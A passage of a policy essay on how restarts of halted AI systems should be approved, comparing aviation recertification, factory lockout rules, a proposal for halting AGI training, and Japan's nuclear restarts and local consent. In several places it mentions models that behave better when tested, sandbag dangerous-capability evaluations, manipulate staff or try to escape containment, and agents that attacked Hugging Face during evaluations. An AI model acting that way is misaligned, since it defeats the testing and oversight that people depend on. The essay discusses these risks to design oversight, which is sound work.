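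Congress could fill part of this gap without licensing every model. A statute might require approval only for systems that an agency has halted, and for close copies of them, until they have run safely for a set period. Those systems would then have something like a certificate, though the agency would still need to write the standards for issuing it.

The agency would also need staff who understand the systems it judges. The FAA assigned more than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff to the 737 MAX full time, and it already employed people who understood flight controls. In 2017 it had failed because it had the legal power to judge the system but too few people who understood it. Giving an AI agency sole control over restarts would be a poor idea if it had to take the developer's word that the system was fixed.

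Some of the FAA's tests have no obvious counterpart for AI systems. Engineers could choose the 5.5-degree limit because they knew how far apart two healthy sensors may drift. A misaligned model might also behave better when it is being tested, which a broken sensor does not do. The containment that was enough for the 787's batteries would be weaker for an AI system, because a misaligned model might try to escape.

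An AI system can also return to service much faster than the 737 MAX did. Mechanics had to modify the aircraft one at a time, so early problems would have appeared while few were flying. A developer can restore a model to millions of users in an afternoon, so an agency that wanted a staged return would have to order it.

Other countries also lack the control over an AI restart that they have over an aircraft's return to service. A country can keep an aircraft out of its airspace, and the treaty that governs civil aviation requires the United States to share safety information about aircraft designed there. No such treaty covers AI models. The European Commission could try to restrict a model under the EU AI Act, but it would have to act on its own initiative and gather its own evidence. The 737 MAX returned to service in China more than two years after it did in the United States, whereas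 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the day after Lutnick lifted his order.

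## The view that restarting should need more approvals than stopping

The FAA required far more evidence to let the 737 MAX fly again than to ground it, but the same agency made both decisions. A more cautious view is that a restart should also need more people to agree, so that one worried person could stop a system but several would have to approve restarting it. Factories have worked roughly this way for decades.

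### Emergency stops and padlocks

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets design rules for emergency-stop buttons on industrial machines. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and the person deciding whether to press the button should not have to think about what else the stop will affect. The machine then stays off until someone deliberately resets the button. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, and a separate command is needed to do that. IDEC, which makes such switches, quotes another clause requiring the machine's instructions to tell users to look for the reason for the stop before they release the button.

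These rules add steps to a restart but don't require more people. The worker who pressed the button could inspect the machine, reset the button and press start without asking anyone.

US lockout rules, which protect people maintaining machines that could start unexpectedly, come closer to requiring several approvals. Under *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a regulation from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, a worker locks the circuit breaker or valve that controls the machine's energy supply, and normally only that worker may remove the lock. In a crew, each member adds a personal lock to a shared lockbox or similar device. If six people are working on the machine, nobody can start it until all six have removed their locks.

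An employer may remove an absent worker's lock after checking that the worker has left the site and trying to contact them, but must make sure they know the lock is gone before they resume work there. An AI restart rule would need a similar exception for absent approvers. A halt can last for months, and if an approver resigns or falls ill in that time, the system could stay off only because nobody can supply the missing signature.

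OSHA also lets workers take the locks off briefly to test a machine. They clear the area, remove the locks, switch on the power and run the test, then cut the power and put the locks back if there is more work to do. Engineers likewise have to run a halted AI system to find out whether a repair has worked, so a restart rule should let them test it under containment without counting the test as a restart.

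The comparison with factories is imperfect. Each member of a maintenance crew only has to confirm that he or she is clear of the machine, and knows this better than anyone else. Someone approving an AI restart has to judge whether a fault is gone, usually from tests that other people ran. Also, workers can reasonably press a stop button without considering the effects only because ISO requires machines to stop without creating new hazards. There may be no safe way to stop an AI system that thousands of organisations depend on.

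### A proposal for AI training

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applies the same idea to a scenario in which the US government has taken over the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in every kind of thinking. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on a production line may pull a cord to stop the line.

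The staff member would need only one other person, a designated contact who carries out the halt. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would have no dealings with the model while in that role, in case it had become good at manipulating people. The staff member might then have an hour to justify the halt in a report to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. The President could also order a halt alone.

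The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership, with legal authority from Congress. If nobody had resolved the concern at a lower level, the board would decide whether to resume training or extend the halt, and it would need a safety case before allowing the restart. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so that the project's managers would not be estimating it themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for decisions that the board can easily reverse and supermajorities for weightier ones, including resuming training after a halt.

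The burden of proof would therefore shift during a halt. At first, whoever wants the run to stay off has to persuade someone more senior, and if that fails, the run presumably resumes. Once the board takes over, the people who want to restart have to win the vote. This arrangement is sensible because it prevents one person from holding up the project for long while still making a serious halt hard to end.

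The proposal is weakest on the stage in between. It does not specify what happens if a senior colleague fails to answer in time, or whether the board must see a safety case even when staff think they have already resolved the concern. Requiring one in those cases would send every false alarm to the board, but not requiring one would let a manager end a halt by declaring the problem fixed. OpenAI's restart of 7 July, which its staff seem to have treated as a routine repair, might then never have reached a board.

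Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary and that some could be very long. A national project with no domestic competitors could tolerate such pauses more easily than a company could, though according to the proposal, fear of foreign rivals might still push the project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

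### The same threshold for both decisions

Running a dangerous system is often much worse than leaving a safe one off, but that alone does not justify requiring more approvals to restart a system than to stop it.

Suppose running the system for a given period would bring a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it has a dangerous fault, and let p be the probability that it has the fault. If leaving the system off has a value of zero, the expected value of running it is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when p is below B/(B + L). If the loss would be nine times the benefit, this threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it would be 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%.

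A bigger possible loss lowers the probability of a fault above which the system should be off, but it lowers it equally for halting and restarting. If that threshold is 10%, the system should be off when the probability is 12% and on when it is 8%, whether or not it is running now. Anyone who wants more approvals for a restart therefore has to show that the two decisions differ in some other way.

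The most obvious difference is the effect of delay. A faulty system keeps running while somebody looks for three people to approve a halt, whereas the only loss from waiting for three people to approve a restart is the benefit the system would have provided in that time.

Waiting for more evidence can also be worthwhile when p is already below the threshold. But some evidence appears only in real use, so the approvers would need a staged return to get it.

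Another possible reason is that a board can reverse a mistaken halt but cannot always undo the harm from a mistaken restart. This argument is strong when the halted system is a model that might copy itself out of its developer's control, and fairly weak when it is a hospital's booking agent.

Finally, the decider may be biased. Suppose the probability of a fault is 15%, but a company that is losing money estimates it at 5%. If a restart is justified only when that probability is below 10%, the company will restart when it should not, and approvers with no money at stake could stop it. But an official who would be blamed for an accident, and hardly at all for the cost of a halt, may overestimate the danger. Adding more officials in the same position would only delay the restart further.

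### How much each signature buys

Suppose three reviewers must all approve restarting a halted system. If each wrongly clears an unsafe system 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will clear it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). A single reviewer would clear it 25 times as often.

Requiring three approvals makes it more likely that a safe system stays halted. If each reviewer independently clears a safe system 90% of the time, all three clear it 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. They therefore hold back a safe system about 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a single reviewer.

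Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage an unsafe system could do. The table shows the expected value of each rule for a system with a 5% chance of a fault and a benefit of 10 units if it is safe, assuming that the system stays off for the whole period if any reviewer objects.

| Approvals required | Loss of 90 if unsafe (threshold 10%) | Loss of 990 if unsafe (threshold 1%) |
|---|---|---|
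| None | 5.00 | −40.00 |
| 1 | 7.65 | −1.35 |
| 2 | 7.52 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 6.89 | 6.53 |
| 4 | 6.23 | 6.15 |

With the smaller loss, one reviewer is best. The system is already below the 10% threshold, so restarting it at once would be better than leaving it off, but a review adds 2.65 units and is worthwhile if the delay loses less than that. With the larger loss, three reviewers are best and a fourth does more harm than good. A law that required three signatures for every restart would be too strict for many ordinary systems. The table leaves out the reviewers' time, which favours fewer reviewers, and the chance to repair and resubmit a rejected system, which favours more.

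The reviewers also don't need to be unanimous. Suppose a board has five members with the same error rates and needs four votes to restart a system. It would clear an unsafe system 0.67% of the time and hold back a safe one 8% of the time. Both rates are lower than those for three reviewers who must all agree. This supports the supermajority that Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, provided the project can find five competent members who judge independently.

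### When reviewers share the same evidence

Reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent if they all read the same file from the developer. Suppose that in 10% of cases involving an unsafe system, the developer's data contain no trace of the fault, so every reviewer misses it. In the remaining cases, each reviewer misses it one time in nine, independently of the others. Each reviewer still misses the fault 20% of the time overall, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2.

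All three reviewers now clear an unsafe system 10.1% of the time instead of 0.8%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 10%. Yet they may hold back a safe system as often as before. For the system with the larger possible loss, a third reviewer would reduce the expected value from 2.20 to 1.91.

Replacing one of the three with someone who collects separate data helps much more. If that person also misses 20% of faults, but independently of the other two, the chance that all three clear an unsafe system falls to 2.2%. In a similar case, EASA found a problem with the 737 MAX by running its own simulator tests. A restart rule should therefore specify what each approver has to examine, as well as how many approvers are needed.

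Even separate tests can share a weakness, because a misaligned model that recognised it was being tested could fool several independent laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell testing from real use, and warns that they may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The approvers would then need a different kind of evidence, such as a study of the model's internal workings.

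### False halts

Letting anybody stop a system produces more needless halts. Suppose a project has 200 technical staff, and in any week each has a 0.1% chance of halting the training run without good reason. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, so the project has about ten needless halts a year. It loses about ten hours if each halt lasts an hour, but about two months if each restart has to wait a week for the board.

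Giving everyone the power to halt therefore does little harm only if somebody can end a mistaken halt quickly, which is difficult under a rule that makes every restart hard. Hastings-Woodhouse also worries that someone might sabotage the project by pretending to have a safety concern. One alternative is to let staff only request a halt and require the compliance or risk team to consider the request quickly. But if a model could become uncontrollable within hours or minutes, as some people fear, even a short review might take too long. The most cautious policy would let staff halt the run immediately and require senior approval to keep it off for more than an hour.

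People may also fail to use a power to stop. Perez describes an accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though none of them needed permission to press it. He died ten days later. An engineer who knows that a halt could lead to a board hearing and weeks of lost work has more reason to hesitate than the riders did, so making restarts harder could reduce justified halts as well as needless ones.

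### When a halt costs lives

Requiring more approvals usually makes a halt longer, unless the approvers can work at the same time, and a long halt can kill people. Some of the best evidence comes from Japan after the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Fourteen months later, no reactor in the country was running, and a restart would involve both a regulator and local governments.

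Power companies replaced the lost electricity by burning more imported coal, gas and oil, which cost more. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) uses the fact that this raised prices much more in some regions than in others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied on nuclear power for 28% of its electricity, and by 14% in Okinawa, which had used none. The government had to approve each increase, so prices jumped at different times in different regions, for reasons that had little to do with household demand.

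The economists used monthly data from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014. They found that households cut their electricity use a month or two after a price rise, and cut it more in winter. They then estimated how deaths varied with temperature, and whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. Their models accounted for differences between cities and seasons and for energy-saving habits after the earthquake, to avoid attributing the effects of these to price changes.

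Neidell and colleagues found that extreme cold killed more people when electricity prices were higher. Most Japanese homes are heated by electric air conditioners, so saving money could mean living in a colder home. They attribute at least 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population, and scaling the figure up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide, or roughly a hundred a month. By comparison, Neidell and colleagues cite a projection that radiation from the accident would eventually kill 130 people.

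An earlier version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), presented the findings as evidence about the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a possible danger before they have proof. A reader commenting on a 2019 blog post with the same title objected to comparing the deaths with those from the Fukushima accident, because that accident had already happened and keeping other reactors off could only prevent a future one.

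The objection is correct, but the halt may still not have been worthwhile. The blog post cites an estimate by The Economist that the evacuation killed at least 2,000 people. If another accident would have killed about as many, the halt had to prevent more than two such accidents in four years to offset the deaths it caused. If an accident would have killed 100,000, a 4.5% chance of preventing it was enough. This comparison counts only deaths, not the people an accident would drive from their homes.

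The claim that the halt killed more people than the accident is also weaker than it looks, because the projected 130 deaths from the accident include only those from radiation. According to the blog post, the 2019 version put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232. The total of 1,362 is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities, so the claim depends on the national estimate. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) gives an official total of 3,810 indirect deaths by the end of 2025, but this cannot settle the matter because it also covers the earthquake and tsunami.

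The economists used the health ministry's monthly death counts, so another commenter was wrong to complain that they had relied on a model without looking at actual death rates. A better criticism is that prices rose partly for other reasons. They went up by 15% in the Chugoku region, which had used hardly any nuclear power, and by almost as much in Okinawa. If prices would have risen by 15% everywhere without the halt, about two fifths of the increase in Tokyo was unrelated to the reactors, and the halt caused correspondingly fewer deaths. But 15% may be too high for other regions, because those that already burned mostly fossil fuels were more exposed to the high oil price of those years.

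He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, estimate that higher prices explain just 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use. Much of the rest came from government campaigns, which set summer saving targets of up to 15% and urged people to use fans or set their air conditioners to 28°C. By comparing targets across regions and years, they estimate that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, with the greatest danger in summer.

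Neidell and colleagues, by contrast, found that higher electricity prices increased deaths in winter but not in summer. Both results could be right, because people may respond differently to a higher bill than to a public appeal. If so, the shortage killed many more than 4,500 people, but many of those deaths resulted from how the government handled it, not simply from the reactors being off. A government that had helped older people keep their air conditioning on could have kept the reactors off with fewer deaths.

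Halting an AI system does less harm if users have something to fall back on, so how many approvals a restart can reasonably require depends partly on how well users have prepared. Fable 5 was off for less than three weeks, and most customers could switch to another model. A hospital that had replaced its booking clerks with AI would be in a much worse position.

One of the blog's commenters defended the Japanese halt, arguing that Fukushima had exposed a plant running with known faults and that no other plant had a proven safety case until a review was complete, so all of them had to stay off. Hastings-Woodhouse would apply much the same rule to AI training, and would limit the board as far as possible to questions of technical safety. It would consider the probability of a fault and the damage it could do, but not the benefit of running the system, which is also part of the threshold. This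 omission matters little for an unfinished model that nobody relies on yet. But the board would need to know how many operations a halt was postponing before it ruled on a system already used in hospitals.

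## The view that the people at risk should consent

Another view is that the people whom a second accident would harm should have a say in the restart. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would consist of technical experts, who would not necessarily be among them. Kenichiro Ishiyama, 77, protested in December 2025 against restarting a nuclear plant in his prefecture. DW quotes him as saying that if something went wrong there, "we would be the ones to suffer the consequences."

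Technical approval cannot supply this consent, because a regulator can estimate how likely an accident is, but whether the risk is worth taking depends on who gains and who loses. Suppose restarting a power plant would bring a country a benefit (B) of 100 if the plant is safe and a loss (L) of 900 if it has a dangerous fault. The country should accept the restart if the probability of a fault is below B/(B + L), or 10%. If the district around the plant would get 5 of the benefit and bear 450 of the loss, its threshold is 5/455, or about 1%. At a probability of 5%, the country has good reason to accept the restart and the district has good reason to refuse it, even if they agree on every technical fact.

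Before a nuclear reactor restarts in Japan, its operator and the government seek local consent, meaning the agreement of the host prefecture and municipalities.

### How Japan's reactors were halted and reviewed

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). About 160,000 people fled, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026).

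No single order halted the rest of the country's reactors. Each had to stop periodically for inspection, and those that stopped after the accident stayed off. Apart from two reactors at Ohi, which ran again in 2012 and 2013, none restarted until 2015.

The government used the halt to replace the certifier. *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, by the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, explains that until 2011 one ministry housed both the organisation that promoted nuclear power and the one that regulated it. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), founded in 2012, is independent of that ministry. In 2013 it issued new standards, which existing reactors also had to meet. They require stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, backup power that would survive a flood, and equipment to limit the damage if the core overheats. They also cover volcanic eruptions, forest fires and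 deliberate aircraft crashes.

The NRA first approves the basic design of the changes to a reactor, then the detailed design and construction plan, along with the operator's safety rules. Inspectors check the finished work, and commercial operation begins only after a final confirmation.

Kyushu Electric's Sendai plant was the first to restart under these rules. When the NRA published its draft approval in July 2014, its chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said the agency had judged whether the plant met the standards and that he would not call it safe. The host city, Satsumasendai, and Kagoshima prefecture consented that autumn, and the first Sendai reactor restarted in August 2015.

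Fifteen reactors had restarted by October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Japan had 54 before the accident, and DW counts 33 that can still operate, so fewer than half of the usable reactors have restarted in fifteen years.

### Consent without a statute

Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy calls the understanding of local communities "essential" to restarting a nuclear plant, but power companies have no legal obligation to obtain local consent, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. They seek it because of long practice and safety agreements with their host communities. At the Genkai plant, for instance, Kyushu Electric sought the agreement of Genkai town and Saga prefecture because of how it had dealt with them when it built the plant.

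In practice, a governor's consent works much like a permit. World Nuclear News' *Fukui governor approves restart of three reactors* describes the governor's consent as the final approval that Takahama 1 and 2 and Mihama 3 needed. But the power has no basis in statute, so it has no statutory limits. A governor has no deadline and need not give reasons, and nobody has settled whether consent can later be withdrawn. An operator might have the legal right to restart without consent, but it would then have to run the reactor for decades while dealing with officials it had ignored.

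### Who counts as local

Before the Fukushima accident, municipalities within about 10 kilometres of a nuclear plant had to plan for an emergency. After the accident, the government widened the zone to 30 kilometres. This required many more towns to plan for an accident but did not give them a say in whether the plant could restart.

An early case was the Takahama nuclear plant in Fukui prefecture, where Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority found in December 2014 that reactors 3 and 4 met the new standards. The Japan Times' *A broader say in reactor restarts* (2014) argued that the government still had to settle what "local" meant and whose consent counted. The 30-kilometre zone around the plant reaches into Kyoto and Shiga prefectures, but the operator, Kansai Electric, needed agreement only from Takahama town and Fukui prefecture.

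The zone around the Genkai nuclear plant includes eight cities and towns in three prefectures. JAIF reports that four of their mayors opposed a restart and the other four agreed to it, some with conditions. Saga's governor consented to restarting reactors 3 and 4 in April 2017, calling the restart "inevitable under the present circumstances", according to Nuclear Engineering International. Both reactors later restarted.

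A practical reason to ask only the hosts is that unanimous consent becomes less likely as more municipalities are asked. If eight municipalities each had an 80% chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, all eight would agree only 17% of the time. But the 30-kilometre line is the government's own judgement of who may have to shelter or flee, and it is hard to justify telling a town to prepare for an accident while excluding it from the restart decision. A vote among the eight, or a right for each to set conditions, would let them influence the decision without giving each a veto.

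In 2018 the Japan Atomic Power Company agreed to seek the consent of five surrounding cities, as well as its host village, Tokai, before restarting the Tokai No. 2 reactor northeast of Tokyo. More than 900,000 people live within 30 kilometres of the reactor.

### Courts and refusals

People without a right to consent have gone to court. In March 2016, at the request of Shiga residents, the Otsu District Court ordered Kansai Electric to stop reactors 3 and 4 at its Takahama plant. Reactor 3 was running, and no Japanese court had stopped a running reactor before. The judges found that the company had not adequately explained its precautions against severe accidents and earthquakes, and had doubts about the evacuation plans. The Osaka High Court lifted the injunction a year later.

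Neighbours can challenge a restart in court, but the rulings are inconsistent. The Fukui District Court blocked the restart of the same two reactors in April 2015, then reversed itself that December under a different presiding judge, although the reactors had changed little in between.

The Mito District Court's ruling on Tokai No. 2 in March 2021 is easier to defend. The court barred the reactor from operating because most of the municipalities around it had no evacuation plan, and those that did had gaps in theirs. It did not find serious errors in the NRA's technical review. Councils of ministries and local governments check evacuation plans, and the NRA does not review them when it approves a reactor. A reactor can therefore pass technical review before anyone has worked out how to evacuate the people living near it.

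The company appealed, but the reactor could not have restarted yet in any case. It received its main permit in September 2018, but its safety works are unfinished. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期* (2026), they will now last until February 2029, largely because builders found gaps in the concrete under a sea wall. The company has set no date for loading fuel, and local authorities are still conducting their own reviews.

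In November 2024 the NRA rejected Tsuruga No. 2's application, the first rejection under the 2013 standards, because the agency could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor building. The owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had also altered geological records it submitted for the review. Local support could not have changed the decision. Consent should be required in addition to a technical finding of safety, because a host community that depends on a plant for jobs may be willing to accept a reactor that should stay off.

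### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata prefecture, is the world's largest nuclear plant and also belongs to TEPCO. The tsunami did not damage it. According to World Nuclear News' *Niigata governor consents to restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors*, unit 7 stopped for inspection in August 2011 and unit 6 in March 2012, and the NRA gave permission to restart both in December 2017.

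By then the prefecture had become the larger obstacle. Investors had noticed this in 2016, when TEPCO's shares rose by the most in over a year after a governor who opposed the restart dropped his bid for re-election (Bloomberg News, *Tepco Rises Most in Year After Governor Opposing Restart Retires*). Niigata then carried out three reviews of its own, on the causes of the Fukushima accident, its effects on health and daily life, and safe evacuation, and finished them in September 2023.

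Meanwhile TEPCO gave the NRA a new reason to keep the plant shut. In 2021 it emerged that an employee had entered the central control room on a colleague's pass and that intrusion detectors had been out of order. That April the NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made operation impossible. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023, after concluding that TEPCO could now be expected to correct such problems itself. The ban concerned TEPCO's conduct, since the reactors had already passed their design review.

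The national government asked Niigata for its consent in March 2024. Three months later Governor Hideyo Hanazumi replied with a list of demands, *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所における安全対策の徹底及び実効性のある原子力防災対策の構築等に関する要望* (花角, 2024). He wrote that the security failures had badly damaged residents' trust in TEPCO. He also cited a December 2022 snowstorm that trapped vehicles on a main road for 38 hours, and the January 2024 Noto earthquake, which wrecked houses and roads. In an accident, people might be unable either to leave or to shelter at home.

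*柏崎刈羽原子力発電所の再稼働問題について* sets out how Niigata Prefecture would decide on restarting the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. The issues were the need for the plant, its safety and trust in TEPCO. The governor would form a judgement based on a technical committee's work, public hearings, an opinion survey and talks with mayors, and then confirm the will of the residents. The committee examined 22 safety topics and found no particular problem with 18. On the other four, including TEPCO's fitness to run a reactor, it found no reason to contradict the NRA.

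More than 140,000 residents petitioned for a referendum, but the prefectural assembly rejected the proposal in April 2025. The prefecture held a survey instead, posting questionnaires to 12,000 adults that September and then approaching 8,344 members of an online panel who lived near the plant, according to the city of Nagaoka's briefing *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所について* (2025).

In the postal survey, 60% of respondents disagreed that the conditions for a restart were in place and 37% agreed. They split 48% to 50% on whether the plant should stay off regardless of the safety measures TEPCO took. These figures come from an analysis by 長岡市 (Nagaoka City, 2025). Nagaoka's own residents were more negative on both questions, and the city has no veto although it lies largely inside the 30-kilometre zone. Jiji Press' *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant* (2025) reports that 61%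 of the online panel thought the conditions had not been met.

World Nuclear News, citing Kyodo, instead reports that 50% supported restarting unit 6 and 47% opposed it. Those figures may come from the question about keeping the plant off for good, since they nearly match the answers to it. If so, the 50% includes people who would accept a restart one day but not yet.

Hanazumi announced on 21 November 2025 that he would consent. He cited the NRA's approval, eastern Japan's weak power supply and the national policy of using nuclear energy. JAIF quotes him as saying that "vague anxieties" were not enough to stop a restart. That is a fair standard for a regulator but an odd one for consent, because it requires residents to justify a refusal, which people who decline a risk do not usually have to do.

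He then asked the assembly whether it still had confidence in him, and said he would step down if it did not. Argus Media's *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025) reports that the motion was attached to a supplementary budget of ¥31 million, or about $197,000. The motion passed on 22 December with a majority led by the Liberal Democratic Party, which also governs nationally. An opponent quoted in RTHK's *Japan poised to restart world's biggest nuke plant* (2025) called it "a political settlement" that ignored the will of residents. The complaint has some force, because members who disliked the restart but wanted to keep the governor could not vote on the two separately.

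Hanazumi conveyed his consent to the industry minister the next day. TEPCO restarted unit 6 on 21 January 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026), and began commercial operation on 16 April. Voters re-elected Hanazumi on 31 May with 554,012 votes to his nearest rival's 230,721. The result is weak evidence of support for the restart, because the reactor was already running and he campaigned on administrative reform and the island gold mines that had become a World Heritage site, according to Jiji Press' *Hanazumi Wins 3rd Term as Niigata Governor*.

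Unit 7 has the same local consent and is still off. The NRA requires each plant to build a backup facility that could protect the reactor's containment after a terrorist attack, and unit 7 missed its deadline in October 2025. TEPCO had hoped to finish in August 2029. On 26 November 2026 it announced that it would revise the schedule after finding uneven concrete, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ* (2026). A rule change in September moved the start of unit 6's five-year period for building the facility, so its deadline is now apparently April 2031 instead of September 2029, though TEPCO's last provisional completion date was even later.

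### Consent in exchange for promises

Hanazumi made his consent conditional on seven commitments from the national government, including better evacuation routes and shelters, closer supervision of TEPCO, and a review of the grants paid to areas around nuclear plants. The government had to make these commitments before the restart but could fulfil them afterwards.

In November 2026 the national government sent Niigata its first written progress report, which 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告* (2026) compares with the prefecture's own figures. The prefecture had identified 88 places on its evacuation roads that needed work, such as widening or protection against landslides. By September none was finished, builders were at work on seven, and the rest were still being surveyed or designed. The target is to complete 82% by March 2030, four years after the reactor restarted. Work had begun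 on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, but most of those were still being designed. A promised forum for bus companies and the armed forces to discuss evacuation had not yet met.

The zone has 416,309 inhabitants. In a severe accident, the 18,345 who live closest to the plant would leave before any radiation escaped, while the rest would first stay indoors. The regulator estimates that an ordinary wooden house roughly halves the dose. A house that collapsed in the earthquake would not provide this protection.

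Supervision of TEPCO has been fairly light. A team led by a deputy chief cabinet secretary met twice in 2026, the second time for 20 minutes. At that meeting TEPCO reported that it had mishandled confidential information and partly lost control of access to the site.

Niigata could have kept more leverage by consenting to one reactor at a time. Unit 7 could not run before 2029, so making its restart depend on finished roads would have done TEPCO little harm before then. Instead, the governor approved both reactors at once, and the prefecture must now rely on an annual report and the risk of political embarrassment.

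### Money, expertise and delay

Critics of local consent argue that operators and the state can buy it. TEPCO has promised Niigata about ¥100 billion over roughly ten years from the plant's operating revenue. That is about a tenth of what the company would gain from restarting units 6 and 7, which World Nuclear News estimates at about ¥100 billion a year. The state is also paying the prefecture about ¥12 billion in grants this fiscal year. TEPCO also gave the prefecture ¥3 billion for reconstruction after an earthquake stopped the same plant in 2007, and some residents saw that payment as preparation for a restart.

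Paying the district for its consent is not necessarily a bribe, because both sides can gain. In the example at the start of this section, with a 5% chance of a fault, the restart is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50 to the whole country, but 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 450 = −17.75 to the district. If the rest of the country pays the district 18, both are better off. If the risk is really the district's own to accept, it also has the right to bargain, for example by refusing 18 and accepting 30.

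However, the money is tied more closely to the reactor than to the risk. The state's grants reach only part of the 30-kilometre zone. Niigata has called this limit irrational, and the November report contains no answer to that complaint. TEPCO's payments also depend on the plant running. If a fault appeared in 2030, the prefecture would lose income by asking for a halt.

The state also paid to shape opinion. 資源エネルギー庁's *新潟県内における広報事業の効果についての調査結果* (2025), a report by the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, lists ten newspaper advertisements, as well as television, radio and station posters, in the winter of 2024–25, before Niigata had decided. The agency also held briefings in 28 municipalities, with about 20 people at each and 562 in total. Hanazumi told the assembly that people who knew more about the safety measures were more likely to support the restart (quoted in World Nuclear News,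 *Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors approved by regional assembly*). The information may have persuaded them, but people who already favoured the plant may also have been more willing to read about it.

Another objection is that governors hold a veto over a matter they do not understand. The objection is persuasive where governors repeat the regulator's work. Niigata's committee, for example, spent years on 22 topics and contradicted the NRA on none. But the prefecture knew more than the NRA about snow, roads and buses, and it had its own reasons to distrust TEPCO. A consent rule would waste less time if it limited local authorities to judging local conditions, whether the operator can be trusted, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

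Delay is the most serious objection in principle to requiring consent, given the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to the long shutdown. At unit 6, however, the need for consent explains less of the fourteen-year delay than one might assume.

| Period | Main reasons unit 6 was off | Months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 – December 2017 | Shutdown after Fukushima; new standards; review of the basic design | 69 |
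| December 2017 – April 2021 | Building work; further approvals; Niigata's own reviews | 40 |
| April 2021 – December 2023 | Ban on moving fuel | 32 |
| December 2023 – March 2024 | No request for consent yet | 3 |
| March 2024 – December 2025 | Local consent; detailed design approval; fuel loading and tests | 21 |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | Final checks | 1 |

The formal consent process took 21 of the 166 months, and the reactor was not ready for most of that time. The NRA approved its detailed design only in September 2024, and TEPCO finished loading fuel in June 2025. Consent alone probably delayed the restart by a few months. The estimate would be higher if TEPCO worked more slowly because it expected Niigata to refuse. The prefecture's reviews may also have contributed to the earlier delay.

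### Harm without a locality

Japan can define the group at risk from a reactor by how near people live to it. Most AI systems have no such clearly defined group, though some come close. If a hospital halts the agent that books its operating theatres, the patients and staff are a known group, and their representatives could reasonably ask for a say before the hospital restarts it. They might insist that the hospital keep enough clerks to run the theatres by telephone, much as Niigata asked for roads. Unlike Niigata, they should confirm that this safeguard is in place before they agree to the restart.

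It is much harder to identify the people at risk from a frontier model. When OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, nobody could have asked Hugging Face for consent, because nobody knew that the agents would attack it. Customers are a poor substitute because they share the benefit of a restart, and a model that finds software flaws could harm people who have never used it.

A legislature could consent for its own country, but not for everyone at risk. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick released Fable 5, he in effect decided for users and bystanders around the world, most of whom had even less say than the people of Kyoto had over Takahama. Compensating them would be no easier, since there is no list of people to pay.

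### The Statement on Superintelligence

One proposal would require the support of the public at large. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports lifting the ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which reprints the statement, gives a count of more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

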